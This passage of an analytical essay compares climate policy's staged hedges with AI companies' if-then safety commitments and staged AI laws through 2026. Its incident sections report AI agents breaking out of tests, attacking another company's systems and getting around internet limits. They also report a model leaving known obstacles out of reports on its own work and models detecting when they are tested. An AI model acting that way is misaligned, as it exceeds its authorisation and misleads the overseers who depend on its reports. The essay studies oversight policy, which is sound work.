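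Some months later, the researchers would give half of each group bad news about climate damage and half good news, and ask whether to raise the tax to $60. If the insurance wording encourages people to postpone action, fewer of those who read it would vote for the increase after bad news. Responses to the good news would show whether people also keep the tax low when they should. The insurance wording might increase support for the first tax but reduce it for the second, so a study that stopped after the first vote could make hedging look better than it is.

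The experiment would have to be larger than most of those described here. Reliably telling 50 percent support from 40 percent takes about 385 people for each wording and each kind of news, and Dutt and Gonzalez had about 50 in each condition. A laboratory version could use Milinski's game, with news halfway through that the target has doubled. Having different players take over at that point would make it more realistic, because the players who hold back money in his game are also the ones who lose it, which isn't the case in climate policy. The existing games may therefore understate the temptation to delay.

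Milinski accepts that a real climate conference is much more complex, but says in the Max Planck Society's *A winning formula for climate change conferences?* that the game captures the basic interaction. That seems fair for the direction of an effect, such as rich players paying more when there is an early penalty. The game does not show how large the effect would be in real negotiations, because a student risking €40 can pay in seconds without consulting voters, a coal industry or treaty partners.

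In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016), players elected representatives to play the climate game for them, a setup closer to real governments. Voters tended to choose selfish representatives, who held back contributions and left fairer ones to make up most of the shortfall. Groups could still reach the target this way.

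In the other study, *COP21 climate negotiators’ responses to climate model forecasts*, researchers asked policymakers at the 2015 Paris conference how much warming they expected by 2100, showed them the range of model forecasts in one of three randomly assigned formats, and asked again. The policymakers moved towards the forecasts but gave them less weight than their own earlier beliefs. Business students who did the same exercise started from similar beliefs and ended up closer to the forecasts. If that holds more widely, experiments on students will exaggerate how readily governments tighten a policy when new evidence shows the problem is worse.

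## Staged AI commitments and laws, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 AI companies began publishing promises with the same three parts as a climate hedge. They would take light precautions at once, test their models for dangerous abilities, and adopt stricter precautions if they found any. Governments then passed laws that take effect in stages. By December 2026 enough conditions had been met and enough dates had passed to check how companies and governments responded.

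For AI, the three-part test has to change to measure a company's first step against its own promise, because nobody had a figure comparable to the starting price that Manne and Yohe gave governments. Most of the evidence on the other two parts also comes from the companies, which run the tests, judge the results and decide what to publish.

### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky (2024), who had developed the idea with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, called these promises if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, the company must have safeguards Y in place, and it will delay if it needs more time. X, the capability threshold, might be the ability to guide someone with basic scientific training through making a biological weapon. Y might be filters that block such help and security that stops thieves from copying the model.

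*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) points out that people can support an if-then commitment without agreeing on whether the danger is close. By then Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks, and sixteen companies had announced that they would write something similar. But a company that expects never to reach the capability that triggers its commitment gives up almost nothing by signing, so the number of signatures is a poor guide to what companies will do once they reach it.

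### Anthropic's policy up to 2025

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the earliest framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the levels laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. It placed its own models at ASL-2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to add much risk. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help.

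Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards. It had not yet worked out what AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4) would require, so it promised to write the ASL-4 tests before training any ASL-3 model.

In October 2024, Anthropic extended the policy's interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It also stopped using the self-copying tasks to trigger stricter safeguards, because it had decided that abilities at that level didn't need them. It admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out everything a model can do, according to its online version history (Anthropic, 2026).

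In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to write the next level's tests in advance, saying that dangerous abilities do not arrive in distinct levels. The promise would have come due two months later, when Anthropic adopted the ASL-3 safeguards. The March update did include part of the promised work, a higher threshold for weapons.

Adopting ASL-3 is nevertheless the clearest case of a company tightening its safeguards because of a threshold it had written down beforehand. Anthropic could no longer show that its newest model was below the threshold for biological and chemical weapons, although it had no proof that the model was above it. It strengthened its security and added classifiers, programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content.

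Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025, believes its defences would have been weaker without the policy. Many departments had to cooperate to build them, and a public goal made it harder for anyone to refuse. He is less positive about security, where staff disagreed about what the ASL-3 standard meant. Some thought it covered theft by the company's own skilled engineers. Anthropic amended the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders in the same month that it adopted the safeguards.

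### Dropping the pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its entire Responsible Scaling Policy. The previous version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), described a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no such general commitment. The company now promises to delay in only two situations, both involving models that could compress two years of AI progress into one: when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards.

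Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections and turned most of what went beyond them into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a "roadmap" of safety goals that it does not treat as binding.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests had not produced clear answers. Claude passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. A laboratory trial took so long that stronger models were available by the time it ended. Second, Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but in its view the US government had moved towards competitiveness and growth instead. Third, the higher levels might require defences against the best state-backed hackers, and the research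 organisation RAND considers such defences impossible at present without help from national security agencies.

The argument behind all three was about competition. If one careful company pauses while the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do research on the most advanced models.

Karnofsky led the rewrite and defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), adding a reason that matters for any hedge. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have obliged Anthropic to slow down or stop, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models were below those thresholds. He didn't think the company had made unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

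On 10 February Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that this was getting harder to rule out and the judgment more subjective. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own aims. Two weeks later the new policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which met part of the old requirement.

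### What the critics answered

Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* were angry about the pledge. One recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another wrote that people had made career decisions based on it. They argued that a company has not committed to pausing if its leaders can rewrite the commitment whenever they think a pause is unwise.

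Karnofsky replied that he had never counted on a company pausing alone, and that his 2024 paper had suggested an escape clause for cases where a less careful competitor was about to pull ahead. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organisation GovAI, traces the history of that clause. It reports that the 2023 policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version widened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The pledge could therefore reasonably be read as nearly unconditional in 2023, but not once the wider exception appeared in the footnotes a year later.

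Williams and Freund worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. They also thought Anthropic's argument about competition should lead it to campaign harder for regulation. But they ended up more favourable than they began, partly because they had never expected the company to pause. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, likewise preferred that Anthropic retreat openly now rather than silently just before a release.

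That is a weak defence of the original promise. If well-informed observers didn't believe the second step would happen, the pledge had the same problem as a carbon tax that firms expect a later government to cut.

Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause when it had no model that it judged to require a pause, so it did not break the pledge. Its reasons concerned competitors, governments and cost. They did not include a smaller danger, since Anthropic said it was now less able to argue that the risk was low. Karnofsky also wrote that the poor prospects for regulation were not recent news. By the definition used for climate policy, the withdrawal deferred the second step. The argument that a lone pause would achieve little may still be correct, as may the same argument about a small country that cuts its emissions alone.

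*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* takes the complaint further. It describes triggers that people might have written in 2020, such as a model that deceives its users or pretends to share their aims, and argues that AI systems have since met or nearly met them without anyone pausing. But it is easy to choose triggers after the fact, and early triggers can be too strict, as Anthropic's self-copying tasks may have been. Still, the company that would have to pay for the second step also decides which triggers were too strict.

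### OpenAI reaches its highest cyber threshold

OpenAI kept its thresholds, and in 2026 its models crossed the top one for cybersecurity. It first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). In the April 2025 version, a model counts as "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. OpenAI must then have safeguards during development as well as at release. It must also halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard, which is easier than putting them in place (Help Net Security, *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold*, 2026).

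On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, would reach this level. Like Anthropic in 2025, it acted before it was certain. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold.

OpenAI then restricted what most customers could do with GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It warned that the safeguards would sometimes mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. The rollout began on 3 September, according to AFP, 27 days after the first announcement.

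The threshold was 16 months old by then, so in this case a condition written in advance did prompt a second step, a set of safeguards. By late October OpenAI had released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Terra, to outside developers and all ChatGPT subscribers on the Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans, at half the price of the model it replaced. OpenAI rates Terra as Critical too, and says it has the protections built for Astra. If those protections work, wide release is consistent with the framework, but outsiders have only limited means of checking whether they do.

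### Pauses after incidents

In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a test and attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI cited both this incident and the possible Critical rating as reasons for strengthening its safeguards. Axios covered the announcement in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run remained on hold until 28 August.

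Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the August pause was due to the threshold and how much to the incident. The cause of the September pause is clearer. On September 20 an agent in training got around the limits on its internet access, and within days OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India. No capability threshold was involved. By mid-November OpenAI had resumed training after cutting the models off from the internet, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the pause as brief.

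Anthropic also stopped some work, though it no longer had a general pledge to pause. In July it had disclosed that its models had got into other organisations' systems during badly configured tests. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The April 2026 update to its policy had made explicit that it could pause whenever it saw fit.

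In February, Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe a policy like Anthropic's would make any leading company pause or significantly slow its AI development on its own. Within seven months, two companies stopped some of their training on their own, but only for weeks and after incidents, so his prediction about policies mostly holds.

A company that responds to an incident is also learning from evidence, but only after something has gone wrong, whereas a threshold was meant to trigger the response beforehand. The response to an incident also addresses that particular failure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company's main repair, which was to isolate models better during training. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, has its strongest models try to break out of the system, and monitors every internal use that involves tools.

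### The model that OpenAI held back

At the end of September OpenAI also cancelled the release of its next flagship model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as Hale (2026) reported on the 29th in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*. Bloomberg quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done. OpenAI found these problems in internal tests and had no published threshold for either quality. No incident involving Astra prompted the decision, although other incidents over the summer had made such behaviour harder to overlook.

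Holding back GPT-6.1 was probably the most expensive restraint of the year, because a flagship model brings in customers and OpenAI was raising money at the time. It lasted nearly two months, until OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November. According to OpenAI's safety document, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly for a similar fault. The document compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 rather than GPT-6.1, so GPT-6.2 may still be an improvement on the cancelled model.

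GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that reaches the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI responded by increasing monitoring, and released the model.

Outsiders know about these steps largely because the companies announced them. METR published its own investigation of the July incident, but there is no comparably independent evidence for any of the threshold decisions. If a company privately judged a model to be just below a threshold, there would be no public record of it. Karnofsky's account of the pressure at Anthropic is a reason to expect that some models are wrongly placed below a threshold.

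### Laws with start dates

Most AI laws tighten on preset dates rather than in response to evidence. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses and places heavier duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or decide on loans. These duties were to begin in August 2026, and in August 2027 for AI built into products that already need safety approval. An amending law moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original 2026 deadline.

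The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies need to comply were not ready. This was a new reason for delay, and punishing companies for failing to meet unwritten standards would be unfair. But the reason has nothing to do with how dangerous the systems are, and if late preparation is enough to move a deadline, a government can postpone its second step by neglecting the preparation. The amending law also tightened the rules in one way, by banning AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material from December 2026.

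California's legislature tried a larger first step in 2024, when it passed SB 1047. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a lighter bill, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. They must also report on catastrophic risk every quarter, according to Williams and Freund.

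New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developer registration begins in November 2026, according to WXXI News. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI. Anthropic counts the California and New York laws and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models as successes of its policy, because they require developers to publish the kind of framework it pioneered.

These laws help regulators learn, since they will see reports that companies previously kept to themselves. But they leave the second step, tightening, largely to the companies. SB 53 sets no level of danger at which a developer must stop. A developer may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic now keeps a separate document to meet its legal duties, so its voluntary policy can change even more freely. From 2027, California's technology department must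 recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, which gives legislators a regular chance to tighten the law but doesn't require them to.

The federal government has gone no further than a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that each company is to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for them. Nobody can enforce the agreement in court, and it does not require a company to take any specific action if an auditor finds a serious problem. The accord came after the summer's incidents and contains no capability threshold.

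The table sets out each promise or decision with what set it off.

| Promise or decision | Trigger | Date | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: write ASL-4 tests before training ASL-3 models | Written threshold | Dropped March 2025 | Lapsed two months before ASL-3 |
| Anthropic: stricter safeguards at ASL-3 | Written threshold that it could not rule out | May 2025 | Adopted and still in place |
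| Anthropic: pause if safeguards are inadequate | Written threshold, never declared crossed | Dropped February 2026 | Delay promised in two narrow cases |
| OpenAI: safeguards at the Critical cyber level | Written threshold | August to September 2026 | Strongest cyber tools restricted, cheaper Critical model widely released by late October |
| OpenAI: August training pause | Incident and possible threshold | August 2026 | Ended within weeks |
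| OpenAI: September training pause | Incident | September 2026 | Training resumed without internet access |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra held back | Internal test results | September 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra released on 17 November |
| EU: duties for high-risk systems | Date in the law | August 2026 and August 2027 | Moved to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California: SB 53 | Date in the law | 1 January 2026 | In force |
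| New York: RAISE Act | Date in the law | 1 January 2027 | On schedule |
| White House accord | None | 29 September 2026 | Voluntary, no conditional second step |

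## How far the climate record applies to AI

Several writers on AI use the history of climate policy as a warning. Most of them worry more about people who oppose any step until the evidence improves than about governments that take a small step and never take the next.

### Asking for more evidence

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) ask readers to guess which of three quotations is about AI. All three urge lawmakers not to act without better evidence, and they are hard to tell apart. One comes from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, another from a 1990 paper in which Fred Singer argued against climate action, and the third from members of Congress who opposed California's AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Casper and colleagues draw on the historians Oreskes and Conway, who found that industries used this argument to delay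 rules on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change.

The quiz doesn't show that the argument is wrong about AI, because the historians' list includes only dangers that turned out to be real. It leaves out cases where someone asked for more evidence and the danger proved imaginary.

Casper and colleagues separate substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a required nutrition label is a process rule. They argue that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because process rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process rules, including registration of powerful models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.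 By their count in February 2025, the European Union had nine fully in place, while the United States and the United Kingdom had one each.

These rules would provide the learning that a hedge depends on, which companies have reasons to neglect. Lawyers advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because a court may later see the documents. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published an account of the cause. The climate record supports the idea, since the EU's first permit market forced factories to measure their emissions and later reforms relied on the figures. But Casper and colleagues acknowledge that process rules lead to stricter ones only if politicians act on what they learn, and in climate policy the main obstacle was usually politicians' failure to act.

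### What California took from oil and tobacco

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, which led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Five of the people who led, wrote or advised on the report had also co-written an article that Casper and colleagues criticised for demanding strong evidence before any "highly committal" policy. Even so, the report and Casper and colleagues recommended similar measures, mainly published safety information, outside testing and incident reports.

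Bommasani and colleagues devote one of their three main case studies to the energy industry. In 1968 the American Petroleum Institute received a report it had commissioned that linked CO2 to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. Exxon's scientists later forecast warming accurately, while the company publicly called such forecasts uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that independent assessors could have given governments the evidence in time to act.

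This explains some of the early delay but not much of what came later. Governments had access to the IPCC's assessments from 1990 and to published carbon prices from seven models by 1996, yet the world reached the recommended starting price about 25 years late. If AI companies are hiding evidence of danger, outside assessment would bring it out, but the climate record gives little reason to expect that publishing it will be enough to prevent delay.

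Their tobacco case is closer to the problem of small first steps. In 1966 the first federal rule required a single line on cigarette packs saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health." The companies had lobbied for that line and against stronger warnings, such as a skull and crossbones proposed in South Dakota. The weak federal rule overrode stricter state efforts, so the first step blocked a stronger second one. A light national AI law that cancelled the California and New York laws could do the same.

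Bommasani and colleagues do not claim that AI companies have the motives of oil or tobacco companies, and they note that AI changes much faster than cars did during the long argument over seat belts. They also cite the Stern Review, a British government study that put the cost of cutting emissions at 1 percent of world output a year and the cost of inaction at 5 to 20 percent. Those figures depend heavily on how much weight Stern gave to future generations, and nobody has comparable figures for AI.

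### The evidence dilemma

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, led more than 100 experts in writing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report describes an "evidence dilemma": AI systems improve faster than evidence about their risks arrives. Governments that act early may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, but those that wait may be unprepared. The previous edition, which Bommasani and colleagues quote, said that a sudden jump in capabilities could then make it impossible to reduce the harm.

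A hedge is one answer to this dilemma, but the experts did not recommend that or any other policy, because their task was to summarise the science. According to the law firm Wiggin, they thought it plausible that AI progress before 2030 would stall, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. A hedge for AI would be hard to design because it would have to allow for such different rates of progress within four years. Manne's group, by contrast, could leave economic growth out of its comparison because growth would hardly affect emissions before 2020.

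### The case for going slowly with rules

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then both computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that anyone can usefully estimate the probability of catastrophe from advanced AI, because there are no past cases to learn from. If they are right, nobody can calculate a first step for AI as Manne and Yohe did for carbon. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they compare AI to electricity and the internet and argue that even if laboratories invent things quickly, businesses and public services take decades to reorganise around them. This leaves time to notice and correct problems. They prefer measures that make society more resilient to many kinds of harm over restrictions aimed at one feared scenario, and they warn that such restrictions could concentrate AI in a few companies.

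This argument is serious for harms that come from widespread use, such as job losses or bad automated decisions, but weaker for harms that start inside a laboratory. Slow adoption by customers gave no protection when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

Bad early rules can also last. Bommasani and colleagues describe how the internet's first protocols, designed for a small community of trusted users, left security flaws that proved very hard to remove. They take this as a reason to get the rules right early, but a mistaken early law could be just as hard to remove. In Webster's climate model, the difficulty of changing a policy later sometimes favoured a weaker start. Even the prospect of a rule can discourage innovation. The economist Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, cites a finding that patents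 on medical implants fell by 35 percent after a possible extension of legal liability.

The economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model the timing directly in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, an economy can move to a faster-growing technology one sector at a time, but the technology may have an undiscovered harmful side. In their example there is a 20 percent chance that it does, and if so the harm appears after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology would then be unable to give it up, and the damage would be one to five times what those sectors produce.

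In this model, people learn as time passes without a disaster. After 20 years without one, the 20 percent chance falls to about 8 percent. The best plan is to let the least dangerous sectors adopt first and the others later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8 percent. The faster-growing technology should spread more slowly because the possible damage grows with its power, while a short delay matters little when the eventual gains are so large.

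This is an argument for adopting the technology gradually, under regulation that starts strict and loosens as years pass without a disaster, much as the carbon price of Bauer and colleagues starts high and falls. Starting with light duties and tightening them later is the reverse. Acemoglu and Lensman warn that their conclusions depend on their assumptions, and the 20 percent comes partly from doubling a figure in a survey of AI researchers.

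Gans changed the assumption about learning. In his model, people can find out whether AI is harmful only by using it. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that AI is harmful, and that using it brings a gain of 1 in each of two periods if it is harmless and a net loss of 3 in each if it is harmful. Without learning, each period has an expected value of 0.7 − 0.9, or −0.2, so it is better not to start. If people learn the truth from the first period and can stop, they continue only if AI is harmless. The second period then has an expected value of 0.7, and the total is 0.5. If they can't stop, the total is −0.4.

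So learning from use is a reason to start quickly when mistakes are easy to undo. Gans found that when they are not, someone inclined to adopt AI should go more slowly, while someone inclined against it may still want a limited trial. With the numbers above and a 26 percent chance of harm, the best choice would be to let about half of the economy start using AI. In his 2024 opinion article *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, he recommended small experiments instead of a pause.

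Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning and ask what a regulator should do when the company knows more than the regulator does and cares less about harm to others. They propose a cap on how far the company may scale up the technology by each date, which the regulator resets as evidence comes in. The regulator needs only its own information to set the cap. If the company chooses to go more slowly because of something it has learned, society does at least as well as if the regulator had chosen the pace.

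They also prove that, among the policies with this guarantee, only the moving cap never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it later. This matters for the doubtful second step in climate policy, where a government could promise a high carbon tax and then benefit from cutting it. Under a moving cap, the regulator does what looks best at each date, so it has no old promise to break. But the regulator in their model always wants what is best for society and can always enforce the cap. In Australia and Canada, the carbon price fell because new leaders wanted something else, and no cap design in the model guards against that.

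### Where the two problems differ

AI changes in months, while the climate and the energy system change over decades. A year of delay is therefore likely to matter more for AI, since a year can bring several new generations of models but adds only about 0.02°C of warming. Because AI changes quickly, the politicians and executives who take the first step will often still be in their jobs when the second is due, so they cannot leave it to their successors. But laws take years to write, so a government can delay action without deciding to. The European Union postponed its deadline for high-risk AI partly because the technical standards were late.

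Far fewer organisations have to act on AI than on climate. Almost 200 countries and billions of people affect the climate, but a handful of companies, most in the United States and China, build the most advanced models. A regulator can inspect six companies more easily than it can meter every boiler, which should make deferral less likely. But a small group of rich companies is good at lobbying, and each can point to an obvious rival when it refuses to slow down. Anthropic cited its rivals as the reason for dropping its general pledge to pause.

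CO2 accumulates, so every postponed cut leaves a larger stock, but many AI harms do not build up this way. A company can switch off a faulty service in an afternoon, and the risk the next day is no higher because it waited. Delay therefore does less damage with such harms than with climate. Delay does more damage where something builds up, such as an economy's dependence on a system or the number of copies of a model that anyone can download. A company cannot recall those copies, so precautions for such a model are useful only before release.

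Evidence also arrives sooner for AI than for climate policy. A government that cut emissions in 2000 might have waited decades to detect the effect on temperature, whereas AI companies saw serious failures and changed their safeguards within weeks in 2026. This makes deferral harder to defend for common harms. For rare disasters, quick evidence may instead make deferral seem safer, because thousands of uneventful days feel like proof of safety. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose nine successful flights helped engineers discount the warnings before its last one. The students who sampled a 5 percent risk a few times and then chose to wait made a similar mistake.

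AI tests also have a weakness that thermometers don't. Bommasani and colleagues report that models can often detect when someone is testing them, so a reassuring result may be misleading.

The usual first steps for AI, such as publishing a safety framework or reporting an incident, cost a large developer very little, while even a small carbon tax raises the price of fuel. Legislators are therefore less likely to put off the first step for AI, and California passed a light law within a year of the governor's veto of a heavier one. The second step is harder, because a company that holds back a flagship model can lose customers and investors while its rivals carry on. An inexpensive first step is little evidence that anyone will accept the second, which may be more likely to be put off for AI than it was for climate.

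The last difference matters most for deciding how large the first step should be. In climate policy, a late response is less effective but still helps, because every ton of emissions a country avoids reduces warming. In AI, whether a late response works depends on the danger. A software company can repair most security holes after an attack, but nobody knows how to undo the release of instructions for a weapon, or how to regain control of an AI system if one ever learns to evade its operators.

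The ten-unit example gives a rough idea of the effect. With a later government that tightens half the time, the best first cut was 3.75 units when failing to tighten did five times as much harm as the missing cuts would have cost. At 20 times the cost, the best first cut would be 6.8 of the ten units. For dangers that allow no late response, starting small is a bad hedge, even if the later government usually tightens as promised. For other dangers, the climate advice applies fairly well.

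### Four ways to make the second step likelier

Lawmakers could write a law that tightens on a fixed date unless they vote to stop it. The best climate evidence for this approach is Europe's emissions cap, which has fallen every year without a new vote, and which later reforms mostly made fall faster. Canada and France, however, abandoned their published schedules. The difference seems to be how hard the schedule was to stop, since the Canadian cabinet needed only an order. Even requiring a new law does not guarantee a date, because the EU passed one to change its AI deadlines. A dated rule also tightens whether or not the danger has grown, which is a drawback if AI proves safer than expected.

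Someone other than the company could decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and Karnofsky's account of the pressure inside Anthropic is a strong reason to try this. Casper and colleagues found that none of the seven governments they surveyed fully required outside risk assessments in early 2025. Climate policy offers no clear case of an independent body whose finding automatically tightened the rules. The IPCC and the Paris stocktakes provide independent judgements, but governments may ignore them. The closest case is the American finding that greenhouse gases endanger health, but the Environmental Protection Agency withdrew it under a president who opposed the limits based on it. A trigger is therefore safer with a body that the government in power cannot instruct. That body would also need to be able to say that a threshold was wrong, since Parson and Karwat describe cases in which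 science moved away from the truth for decades.

A third proposal is to create groups that lose money if the rules weaken. Germany's renewable energy industry is evidence for this approach, but the American tax credits of 2022, which Congress soon cut, are evidence against it. Europe's free permits had the opposite effect, because the firms that received them lobbied to keep the rules weak. For AI, the choice of group would matter a great deal. Bommasani and colleagues mention insurance. An insurer that has to pay for damage has a reason to want strict testing, whereas an auditor paid by the company it checks has a reason to be lenient.

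Finally, governments could enforce the first step, however small. The games described earlier suggest that an early target changes what people pay only if missing it carries a penalty, and the Paris pledges are consistent with this. Even an enforced rule can be repealed, as Australia's carbon price was. The White House accord has no penalty. Casper and colleagues suggest an approach that would suit light duties, letting courts compare a developer's safety records with those of its competitors. A company that tested less than its rivals would then risk a penalty before any threshold applied.
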